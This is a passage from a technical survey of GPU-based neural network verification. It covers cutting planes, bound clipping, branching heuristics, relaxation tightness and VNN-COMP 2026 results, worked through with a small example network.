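Adding up the constraints a ≤ y + 2(1 − δ), and using y1 + y2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2, gives

z ≤ 6 − 2s.

In the linear program, s can be 1.5, which allows z = 3. But s counts neurons, so it must be 0, 1 or 2, and for each of these values one of the two inequalities gives z ≤ 2. The solver can add z ≤ 2 as a cut, which proves the property without splitting.

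Zhang and colleagues extended β-CROWN to GCP-CROWN, which accepts arbitrary cuts. Each cut gets a multiplier, just as each split condition does, and can involve neurons from any layer as well as the δ variables. Zhang and colleagues used CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, with its branching switched off so that it only searched for cuts. It ran on the CPU while the GPU ran branch and bound in parallel. After each round, the GPU program collects any new cuts. The cuts hold for the whole problem, so every subproblem can use them.

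The two processes work at different speeds, so GCP-CROWN starts with the subproblems closest to being proved, which need few or no cuts, and leaves the hard ones until CPLEX has found stronger cuts. Most verifiers at the time started with the subproblems that had the worst bounds.

On the same 100 properties for the Base network, GCP-CROWN took 4.1 seconds on average and needed 2,581 subproblems. It had no timeouts on any of the three networks. Most of the improvement over β-CROWN's average of 118 seconds comes from three properties on which β-CROWN timed out, which account for 108 of those seconds. On a harder benchmark, oval21, GCP-CROWN proved 22 or 23 properties (the paper's text and table differ), compared with 11 for the best competition entry of 2021.

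Zhang and colleagues also gave the MILP solver Gurobi the tight neuron bounds from α-CROWN and let it do the whole search. On the Base network, Gurobi needed only 8,523 subproblems, compared with 208,018 for β-CROWN, but took almost three times as long. Both timed out on 3% of problems. Cuts greatly reduced the number of subproblems Gurobi had to search, but it spent far more time on each one.

α,β-CROWN uses cuts from a MILP solver only on smaller networks, because on large ones the solver may not return any before time runs out. It can also use a MILP solver to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. In 2021, Wang and colleagues did this for networks with up to eight layers of 100 or 200 neurons and let the solver use 80% of the time budget. The search itself runs on the GPU, but on small networks a CPU still computes some of the cuts and bounds that shorten it.

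### Learning from closed subproblems

For large networks, the search can supply its own cuts. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, introduced a method called BICCOS that derives a cut from every subproblem the verifier closes. If the property holds whenever neuron 3 is active and neuron 8 is inactive, a counterexample can't have that combination, so

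δ3 − δ8 ≤ 0.

In general, let P be the set of neurons fixed as active and N the set fixed as inactive. The cut is

(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. This is the same information as a learned clause in an SMT solver. As an inequality, though, it fits into the GPU's matrix arithmetic, and it can tighten the bounds of subproblems that have not yet split on those neurons. All subproblems share one set of cuts.

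A cut does not help in the branch next to the one that produced it. In the small network, closing node 2 gives the cut δ1 ≥ 1, which requires neuron 1 to be active, but neuron 1 is already active in the only other branch. BICCOS therefore also grows several shallow trees with different splits before the main search. A second tree could start by splitting on neuron 2, where the inactive case has a bound of 2 and gives the cut δ2 ≥ 1. With both cuts, only the case where both neurons are active remains, and its bound is 2·x1 ≤ 2. After a short time, BICCOS keeps all the cuts but only one of the trees.

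Shorter cuts exclude more combinations, so BICCOS tries to remove neurons from each cut. It keeps the neurons with positive multipliers, then drops some of those whose splits improved the bound least. It then recomputes the bound, and if the subproblem still closes, the shorter cut is valid. BICCOS also searches level by level, because subproblems near the root have fewer fixed neurons and give shorter cuts.

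Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on competition networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, where cuts from a MILP solver did not help. BICCOS proved 125 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 140 on Tiny-ImageNet, while β-CROWN proved 119 and 135. The advantage was smaller in the later tests for *Clip-and-Verify*, where BICCOS proved 121 and 138 and β-CROWN proved the same numbers as before.

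NeuralSAT pursues the same goal by adapting an SMT solver. It keeps the solver's DPLL(T) loop, including learned clauses and restarts, but replaces the general-purpose arithmetic procedure with one designed for neural networks (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023, *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes this procedure, which uses linear programming and propagated bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. On the small network, the propagated bound z ≤ 2 for node 2 would let NeuralSAT learn a clause requiring neuron 1 to be active.

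According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the first competition version of NeuralSAT used a GPU together with Gurobi for linear programs, and its developers later added parallel search to its clause learning. α,β-CROWN started with batched search and later added the BICCOS cuts, which work like clauses, so the two tools have become more alike. Comparing them doesn't show how much clause learning helps, because they also differ in their bounds, splitting rules and code.

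### Tightening the hidden layers

A split that fixes one neuron also excludes part of the input box, which could narrow the intervals of many other hidden neurons and make some of them stable. Verifiers rarely used this because recomputing every hidden bound for every subproblem takes too long. They computed the hidden bounds once, at the start, and then mainly improved the bound on the output.

*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou and colleagues, updates the hidden bounds without another full pass. Bound propagation has already expressed each hidden neuron's bounds as linear functions of the inputs, so a verifier that stores these functions can re-evaluate them on a smaller input region. In one example with about 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full pass.

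The simpler version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. At the root of the small network, the verifier has the bound z ≤ x1 + 2. A counterexample needs z > 2.5 and therefore x1 > 0.5, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the box. On what remains, y1 and y2 both lie between −0.5 and 2. Their upper lines become 0.8·y + 0.4, and

z ≤ 0.8·(y1 + y2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without a split, whereas splitting the input box needed two rounds to isolate the same region. The verifier can use split conditions in the same way. If a neuron is fixed as active, its linear upper bound must be at least zero, which constrains the inputs.

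Shrinking a box loses information when the constraint cuts across it diagonally. The condition x1 + x2 ≥ 0, for example, removes half of the small network's input square but still touches all four sides, so the box can't shrink. The other version, complete clipping, keeps the constraint itself. To bound a neuron from below, it minimises a linear function a·x + c over the box subject to g·x + h ≤ 0. With a multiplier β, this becomes a search for the highest point of

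the minimum over the box of (a + β·g)·x + c + β·h.

As β varies, this function is a chain of straight segments that rises to a peak and then falls. Its slope changes only where some entry of a + β·g is zero, at β = −a_j/g_j. The program sorts these points and finds the peak exactly, with no gradient steps. If there are several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that a round took 2.8 milliseconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to produce about equally accurate bounds, even when limited to ten simplex steps.

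The table shows the effect of clipping on three benchmarks in which the verifier splits the input box. Times are totals for all properties proved, and clipping barely changed the number proved.

| Method | lsnc (controllers): time | Subproblems | ACAS Xu: time | Subproblems | nn4sys (computer systems): time | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 115 s | 142 million | 281 s | 7.2 million | 1,581 s | 4.4 million |
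| Relaxed clipping | 99 s | 92 million | 151 s | 3.1 million | 1,194 s | 2.7 million |
| Complete clipping | 84 s | 5.3 million | 169 s | 1.5 million | 2,846 s | 2.1 million |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc but reduced running time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor measure of speed, because some verifiers spend much longer on each one than others. Relaxed clipping removed fewer subproblems but saved time on all three benchmarks.

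For large image classifiers, where the verifier splits on ReLUs, adding clipping to BICCOS increased the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on Tiny-ImageNet. Another 37 and 13 properties, respectively, remain undecided because the verifier did not prove them and an attack found no counterexample.

### Choosing which neuron to split

A good choice of neuron can shrink the tree by a large factor, while a poor one doubles the work and barely changes the bounds. In the small network, both neurons are equally good. A real classifier can have thousands of unstable neurons, and bounding both subproblems for each one would take far too long.

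The BaBSR branching rule scores each neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the final bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons with the highest scores, computes actual bounds for the subproblems created by splitting each one, and chooses the neuron with the largest improvement. This step suits a GPU, which can compute the trial bounds in batches.

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with both rules. On the Base network, FSB reduced the average number of subproblems from 509,608 to 208,018 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. On the Deep network, it reduced subproblems from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. A smaller tree saves little time when the GPU could already bound most of the larger tree in a few batches.

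Other researchers have trained a graph neural network to choose the splits. With linear programs on a CPU, this reduced the average number of subproblems on the Base network from 1,021 to 565 and the time from 2,368 to 1,795 seconds. Better splits save more time when each subproblem takes longer to solve.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tries to improve these choices with lookahead, which tests several candidate decisions before committing to one. SAT solvers, which search over true-or-false variables, have long used this method. As with FSB, computing the trial bounds takes time that the verifier could have spent on the search itself, so the best number of trials depends on how many subproblems a good choice removes and whether the GPU has spare capacity.

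### What larger batches cost

A larger batch makes better use of the GPU but requires more work before any results are available. Suppose a verifier expands the small network's search tree by two levels at once. It bounds the root, both cases for neuron 1 and all four combinations, which makes seven nodes instead of five. Two of them are unnecessary, because the case with neuron 1 inactive closes without another split. On a GPU these two might take no extra time, since they fill lanes that would otherwise be idle.

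The waste grows with the size of the batch. Splitting one subproblem into a batch of 1,024 takes ten levels of splits. If the verifier chooses all ten before it computes any new bounds, it can't use the results of the first split to choose the second. It also can't apply a cut from one closed subproblem to the others in the batch.

In plain β-CROWN, search order makes little difference to a proof, because the subproblems don't share information and the verifier has to verify all of them. The order matters when a counterexample exists, since the search can stop as soon as it finds one. It also matters when subproblems share cuts, which is why GCP-CROWN starts with the easiest subproblems and BICCOS starts with those nearest the root.

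Faster hardware can't overcome exponential growth. If every split doubles the number of subproblems, a GPU that is a thousand times as fast gets through only ten more levels in the same time. Zhou and colleagues tested *Clip-and-Verify* on the stability of a neural network that controls a small drone, over a wide range of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days, but with complete clipping it finished in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems. For a larger range of states, only complete clipping succeeded, taking 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

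## How tight are the bounds, and what does tightness cost?

A GPU verifier can compute many loose bounds or fewer tight ones in the same time. Which is better depends heavily on how the network was trained. The fastest methods prove nothing on some networks, but on others they prove almost as much as methods that take 14 times as long.

### What each bound ignores

The table lists the main kinds of bound, roughly from loosest to tightest. The third column gives each method's upper bound on z in the small network, where the true maximum of z is 2. The last column estimates the computation for a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs, counted in steps of one multiplication and one addition.

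| Bound | What it ignores | Bound on z | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | which inputs produce which values | 4 | 20 million steps |
| CROWN-IBP | the same, but only when bounding hidden layers | 3 | 120 million steps |
| Full linear bounds | all but one lower line for each ReLU | 3 | 90 billion steps |
| Optimised slopes | the same, but with better lines | 3 | at least 90 billion steps per round |
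| Linear program | how neurons in a layer vary together | 3 | about 20,000 linear programs |
| Semidefinite program | relations more complex than products of two values | 2.41 | grows with the cube of the number of neurons |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | relations outside the chosen groups | 2 | linear programs with many extra constraints |
| Exact | nothing | 2 | up to 2^k cases for k unstable neurons |

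Bounding methods can't be strictly ranked by tightness. Interval bounds are sometimes tighter than linear bounds, as they were for the lower bound on z. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) notes that semidefinite programs are tighter than linear programs on some networks and looser on others.

CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and back-substitutes only from the output. In the ten-layer network, it carries ten rows of coefficients back to the input once, whereas full linear bounds need 1,000 rows from every hidden layer. CROWN-IBP therefore takes about 750 times less computation, but its loose hidden intervals also make the ReLUs' upper lines loose and leave more neurons unstable.

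Zonotopes offer another compromise. A zonotope writes every neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. In the small network, the inputs x1 and x2 can serve as the first two variables. For an unstable ReLU, the method uses a lower line parallel to the upper one and adds a new variable for the gap between them. With e3 and e4 as the new variables, the output is

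z = x1 + 1 + (e3 + e4)/2,

which lies between −1 and 3. Shared variables preserve some of the relationships between neurons, which is why x2 cancels. Salman and colleagues report that CROWN and DeepPoly achieve better results than zonotope methods because they can choose the lower slope freely.

Zonotopes suit a GPU because an affine layer multiplies the matrix of coefficients on the shared variables by the layer's weight matrix W. One forward pass bounds every neuron, without returning to the input from each layer. But each unstable neuron adds a column to the coefficient matrix. With 1,000 inputs and 5,000 unstable neurons so far, the matrix for a layer of 1,000 neurons takes 24 MB, so a batch of 512 images takes about 12 GB. Images also have different numbers of unstable neurons, so a batched program has to pad the smaller matrices.

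### The convex relaxation barrier

The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU over an interval is a triangle, bounded above by one line and below by two, ReLU(v) ≥ 0 and ReLU(v) ≥ v. Linear bound propagation has to combine the two lower lines into one, while a linear program can keep both.

Salman and colleagues showed that no method can give a tighter bound than a linear program over these triangles if it relaxes each neuron separately using only the interval of that neuron's input. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to intervals, CROWN, DeepPoly and several methods based on dual problems, which search for multipliers instead of neuron values.

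The small network shows what these methods lose. Since ReLU(y) = (y + |y|)/2 and y1 + y2 = 2·x1,

z = x1 + (|y1| + |y2|)/2.

A method that treats the neurons separately uses only the bounds |y1| ≤ 2 and |y2| ≤ 2, so the tightest upper bound it can prove is z ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. But |y1| + |y2| never exceeds 2, so |y1| reaches 2 only where y2 is 0.

To test whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the hidden neurons' bounds. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first three result columns give the percentage of test images that each method could not prove robust, including misclassified images. The last column gives the percentage for which the MILP solver found a misclassification.

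| Training | ε | Linear bounds | Best linear program | MILP, up to an hour | Misclassification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 75.9% | 65.7% | 48.7% | 20.4% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 71.3% | 61.6% | 34.4% | 16.3% |
| With linear bounds | 0.1 | 18.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

On the first two networks, the linear programs proved about 10% more of the test images robust than linear bounds did. The MILP solver proved another 17% on the first network and 27% on the second, even though it ran out of time on some images. Most of the looseness therefore comes from relaxing neurons separately. Faster hardware can't remove it, so a GPU verifier needs to split neurons, add cutting planes or use a different kind of relaxation.

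In a second test, Salman and colleagues measured the largest perturbation that each method could prove harmless. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, this perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest one found by a successful attack. They used only ten images from each dataset because the linear programs took so long to solve.

### When linear bounds beat a linear program

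A linear program gives the tightest triangle-based bound only if the hidden neurons' intervals are also as tight as possible. Computing those intervals takes two linear programs per neuron, and a layer's programs can't start until the earlier layers are finished. Many verifiers therefore compute the hidden intervals with a faster method and solve a linear program only for the output. Linear bounds with optimised slopes can be tighter than the bounds from this approach because they also tighten the hidden intervals.

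Suppose we extend the small network with a second hidden neuron layer and a skip connection, so that its output is

f = ReLU(z − 1) − z/2.

The true maximum of f is 0. CROWN's rule of thumb for the lower slope gives −2 ≤ z ≤ 3, so the new ReLU's input lies between −3 and 2. Its upper line is 0.4·(z + 2), which gives

f ≤ 0.8 − 0.1·z.

A linear program for the output enforces z ≥ 0, since z is a sum of ReLU outputs, so its bound is 0.8. But it can't change the upper line, which came from the looser interval.

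Optimising the slopes instead raises the lower bound on z to 0 before the verifier draws the new upper line. The ReLU's input now lies between −1 and 2, the line becomes 2z/3, and

f ≤ 2z/3 − z/2 = z/6 ≤ 0.5.

Plain gradient steps have therefore produced a tighter bound than the linear program. In a deeper network, the final bound depends on the hidden intervals, which depend on the slopes used to compute them, so α-CROWN can optimise all these slopes jointly. This doesn't break the barrier, because a linear program that also recomputed the hidden interval would get 0.5 too. In general, optimised slopes can't beat linear programs that compute the best interval for every neuron.

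### GPUPoly against CROWN-IBP

Müller and colleagues tested how much tighter bounds help by running GPUPoly, which computes full linear bounds, and CROWN-IBP on the same V100 GPU. Both tools ran on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image that the network classified correctly. The table shows five of the ten networks. Its last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the share of images proved by the median time per image.

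| Network and training | Perturbation | Images | Proved: CROWN-IBP | Proved: GPUPoly | Median time: CROWN-IBP | Median time: GPUPoly | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500, ordinary | 8/255 | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 130 µs | 9.06 ms | 0 against 82 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 | 900 µs | 4.54 ms | 400 against 140 |
| MNIST, IBP_large_0.2, CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 9,895 | 4,071 | 7,122 | 190 µs | 9.04 ms | 2,200 against 80 |
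| MNIST, IBP_large_0.4, CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 | 190 µs | 2.92 ms | 5,000 against 330 |
| CIFAR-10, IBP_large_8_255, CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 | 270 µs | 3.83 ms | 2,700 against 190 |

On the network with ordinary training, CROWN-IBP was about 70 times as fast as GPUPoly but proved nothing. On the last CIFAR-10 network, CROWN-IBP was about 14 times as fast, and the number of images the two methods verified differed by only nine. If every image took the median time, CROWN-IBP would finish this test set in 1.2 seconds and GPUPoly in 17 seconds.

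These rates are rough because they use median times, which don't reflect the few images that take GPUPoly very long on networks trained to be provably robust. Its true rate on the last four networks is probably lower than the table suggests. On networks with ordinary training, the times are roughly normally distributed, so the estimate of 82 proofs per second is more reliable. GPUPoly also does extra work to guard against rounding errors.

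Speed also depends on implementation. The CROWN-IBP program did not support residual networks, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own version without batching. CROWN-IBP should need less computation than GPUPoly, but on their largest network, which was trained with DiffAI, this version took a median of 59 seconds per image, about 1,700 times as long as GPUPoly's 34.5 milliseconds.

Certified training alone doesn't guarantee that a fast bound will be tight enough. On ConvLarge, which was trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training, CROWN-IBP verified 1,166 fewer images than GPUPoly. Results on the two MNIST networks trained with CROWN-IBP suggest that the size of the perturbation also matters. Judging by their names, one was trained at a perturbation of 0.4 and the other at 0.2. The two methods verified almost the same number of images on the first network at 0.3, but CROWN-IBP verified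 3,051 fewer on the second at 0.258. A fast bound seems to work best when the network was trained with that bound and for perturbations at least as large as those being verified.

### Training a network to suit a bound

Certified training includes a bound in the training loss. At each step, the program computes bounds for a batch of images, finds how they depend on the network's weights, and changes the weights to improve them. This makes the network easier to verify with the same bounding method.

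A variation on the small network shows how this works. Let the weights on x2 be t and −t instead of 1 and −1, so that

y1 = x1 + t·x2 and y2 = x1 − t·x2.

For every t between 0 and 1, the true maximum of z is 2. The interval bound is 2 + 2t, which is 4 in the original network. Its derivative with respect to t is 2, so gradient descent lowers t. When t reaches 0, the interval bound is 2 and therefore exact.

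The true maximum doesn't depend on t, so its derivative with respect to t is 0. Training with an exact solver would therefore leave t unchanged, and the network would stay just as hard to verify with intervals. Salman and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training against attacks targets the true worst case, and linear bounds left 71.3% of images unproved on a network trained this way, but only 18.3% at the same perturbation size on a network trained with linear bounds.

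Exact solvers are also far too slow for training, and they don't directly supply the gradients it needs. Their running time varies so much between images that one hard image could delay a whole batch, while bound propagation applies the same sequence of arithmetic to every image.

The bound used in training doesn't have to be tight at the start. Salman and colleagues make this point about their convex relaxation barrier, citing Gowal and colleagues' interval training. The barrier matters much more to someone who has to verify an existing network and can't retrain it.

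Certified training usually makes a network less accurate. In the small example, setting t to 0 makes the output ignore x2. Müller and colleagues' ResNet18 correctly classified 823 of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images after training against attacks, but only 372 after DiffAI training. GPUPoly proved 648 of the 823 robust to changes of 1/500 per pixel, and 268 of the 372 robust to changes of 8/255, about 16 times as large.

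### Using the previous layer's values

One way to get past the barrier is to still bound each neuron separately, but relate its output to its individual inputs instead of only to their weighted sum. In the small network, ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives z ≤ 2, the exact answer.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops tighter inequalities for general ReLU networks. A neuron can have exponentially many of them, so the verifier generates only the useful ones. The paper's fast propagation-based method outperformed the best possible method within the convex relaxation barrier, but the comparison covers tightness and doesn't measure how well the method uses a GPU.

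### Bounding several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations use constraints that link several ReLUs. For the small network, the fact that |y1| + |y2| ≤ 2 gives

ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2) ≤ (y1 + y2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

The difficulty is choosing which neurons to group. A layer of 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate multi-neuron constraints for only a small set of neurons. Their method first bounds every neuron separately. It then uses rules designed for branch and bound to select the neurons whose relaxations seem most problematic, but bounds them together instead of splitting them. It uses the new constraints to tighten the other bounds and can then repeat the process.

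Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. The extended solver solved 49% more problems than basic Marabou, with 17% less running time. This shows that a few well-chosen constraints can save more time than they take to compute, at least in a CPU-based solver. A GPU verifier could use the constraints much like cutting planes, with one multiplier for each, but generating them is harder to batch because each subproblem may need a different group of neurons.

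### Semidefinite bounds without the large matrix

A semidefinite program reasons about squares and products of neuron values. It collects these in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of true products satisfies. In the small network,

y1² + y2² = 2·x1² + 2·x2² ≤ 4,

which implies that |y1| + |y2| is at most √8, or about 2.83. This gives z ≤ x1 + 1.41 ≤ 2.41 and proves the property z ≤ 2.5 without a split.

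Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SDP-CROWN* that full semidefinite methods are impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, even with hardware acceleration. SDP-CROWN avoids the large matrix these methods require by using semidefinite programming to derive a better formula for linear bounds.

SDP-CROWN applies when the input set is a ball, meaning the perturbation's total length is limited, instead of a box, which limits each pixel separately. Standard linear bounding methods first enclose the ball in a box to construct their relaxations. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values.

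Suppose the small network's inputs lie in a disc of radius 1. Each hidden value then lies between −√2 and √2, so standard linear bounds give z ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. (This matches the semidefinite bound for the square only by coincidence.) In the disc, y1² + y2² ≤ 2 also holds, and hence |y1| + |y2| ≤ 2, so SDP-CROWN gets the tighter bound z ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

Both methods have the same slopes here, and only the constant differs. For a layer whose inputs v lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that

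c·ReLU(v) ≥ g·v − ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂

for any choice of slopes g. The last term takes the smallest of the three values for each neuron, squares these, adds them up and takes the square root. Standard linear bounds add up the absolute values instead, which can make the term up to √n times as large. If the ball isn't centred at zero, SDP-CROWN needs one extra parameter per layer, which it can optimise together with the slopes.

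Chiu and colleagues tested the method on 200 images per network with one V100 GPU. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust and the average time per image. The "limit" column shows how many images were still classified correctly under attack. The Lipschitz method calculates how much each layer can stretch a perturbation and multiplies the results.

| Network | Limit | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN |
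|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 55.5% | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 20% (210 s) | 39% | 49% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% | 63.5% (73 s) |

On ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons, α-CROWN and GCP-CROWN verified far fewer images than a simple Lipschitz calculation that takes about a second for the whole network. Branch and bound and cutting planes barely helped, so a better relaxation mattered more than a longer search. But on the small MNIST network, GCP-CROWN verified more images than SDP-CROWN. A full semidefinite program verified 53%, close to the limit, but took about 18 minutes per image.

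The comparison favours methods that rely on the size of the whole perturbation, because Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants. The results also don't apply to the per-pixel perturbations in most verification benchmarks, where standard linear bounds do much better.

### Curved bounds

The relaxations so far replace a ReLU with straight lines, but a polynomial can follow its bend more closely. For an input v between −2 and 2,

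ReLU(v) ≤ (v + 2)²/8.

At v = 0 this gives 0.5, whereas the straight upper line gives 1. Applying it to both hidden neurons in the small network gives

z ≤ (x1² + x2²)/4 + x1 + 1 ≤ 2.5,

which is just enough to prove the property.

The verifier still has to find the polynomial's largest value over the input box. It can bound this value by writing the polynomial in Bernstein form, which is a weighted sum of standard polynomials. The polynomial's true range lies between the smallest and largest weights, called coefficients. For example, x² − x has the coefficients 0, −0.5 and 0 for x from 0 to 1, so it lies between −0.5 and 0, although its true minimum is −0.25.

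The number of the polynomial's coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and its degree can double at every layer. *BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues) reduces the memory needed by storing each term as a product of one-variable polynomials. In tests on networks with five layers and 25 neurons per hidden layer, the new version could handle up to 25 inputs with 10 GB of GPU memory, while an earlier version that stored the full array of coefficients ran out of memory at 6. With 20 GB, the new version could handle up to 47 inputs and the earlier one 8.

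The new format saves more memory than time. The GPU generally still has to compute every entry of the full array to find the largest coefficient, though it doesn't store them. If all inputs are nonnegative, a shortcut avoids this computation. Even 47 inputs are far fewer than the 784 of an MNIST image, so the method is better suited to small controllers than to image classifiers.

On small random networks, Fatnassi and colleagues report bounds at least as tight as α-CROWN's and an average fivefold speedup. On six control benchmarks, their Bernstein method gave the tightest bounds on only three, according to their table, although they write that it always did. CROWN was tighter on two, and an earlier version of the Bernstein method was tightest on the other. CROWN took between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds on every benchmark, which suggests that start-up accounted for much of its time on these small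 networks.

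## Which approach settles more problems on hardware of equal cost?

At VNN-COMP 2026, all verifiers ran on machines that cost the same to rent. The best GPU verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while the best entrant on a CPU-only machine settled 1,551. This gap overstates the GPU's contribution, because the tools also differ in their algorithms, their tuning and the networks they support. On the small ACAS Xu networks, an exact solver on a CPU proved every property that holds.

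### Machines, time limits and points

The organisers ran all the tools on rented Amazon servers, and each team chose one of three machines.

| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU | Entrants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |

At these prices, an A10G costs about as much as 32 virtual CPUs and 128 GB of memory.

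A competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Each benchmark's proposer sets its time limits, which are supposed to total no more than six hours. Ladner and colleagues list 116 seconds per problem for ACAS Xu and 20 seconds for safeNLP, a set of small sentence classifiers. The main ("regular") track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the entrants had voted for, with an average limit of 141 seconds per problem.

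The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. Tools get no bonus for speed, so a CPU verifier that takes 100 seconds to prove an ACAS Xu property gets as many points as a GPU verifier that takes two seconds.

### The results in 2026

The table lists the top six tools and the three that ran without a GPU.

| Place | Tool | Machine | Score | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
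|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | GPU | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | GPU | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | GPU | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | GPU | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | GPU | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | CPU | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
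| 11 | nnenum | CPU | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | CPU | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |

Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes and MILP solving with branch and bound on the GPU. Two developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes and branch and bound.

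The CPU entrants use very different methods. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample with a gradient attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up without splitting the problem if neither proves the property. nnenum tracks the exact set of values that each layer can produce, splitting the set at unstable neurons and using linear programs to discard impossible pieces. SobolBox samples inputs and optimises from the most promising ones. It reports a property as proved when this search finds no violation, so its 204 reported proofs do not guarantee that the properties hold.

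The gap between GPU and CPU tools is smaller for counterexamples than for proofs. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A gradient attack needs to find only one bad input, which it can do quickly on a small network without a GPU. The counterexample counts also depend heavily on safeNLP, which supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 problems and more than half of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples. Proofs therefore give a better comparison, and α,β-CROWN produced almost three times as many as nnenum.

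### How much of the gap comes from the hardware?

nnenum's total is low partly because it settled problems in only 12 of the 24 benchmarks. Within those 12, it settled 63% of the problems and α,β-CROWN settled 99%. The other 12 benchmarks account for about 60% of the difference between the two verifiers' scores.

Narrow coverage can reflect a tool's limits as well as its developers' choices. nnenum was also entered for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but settled none of the 18 problems. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15.

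SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute bounds with auto_LiRPA, so comparing them helps separate the effect of search from that of the GPU. On malbeware, a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 problems. On the CORA team's image classifiers, it settled 147 of 180, and α,β-CROWN settled 152. A CPU can therefore compute linear bounds within the time limit on many networks. SuperSimple does much worse when a proof needs splitting. On ACAS Xu, for example, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

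NNV, from Vanderbilt University, came fifth on a GPU machine, but all its methods run on the CPU except a statistical one that gives only probabilistic guarantees. With half as many virtual CPUs as nnenum, NNV reported 1,028 proofs to nnenum's 683, although the published totals don't separate its statistical results from its exact ones. The low scores on the CPU-only machine therefore partly reflect which teams chose it. A GPU machine did not guarantee a good result either, since ACT and Agate used one and scored lower than SuperSimple.

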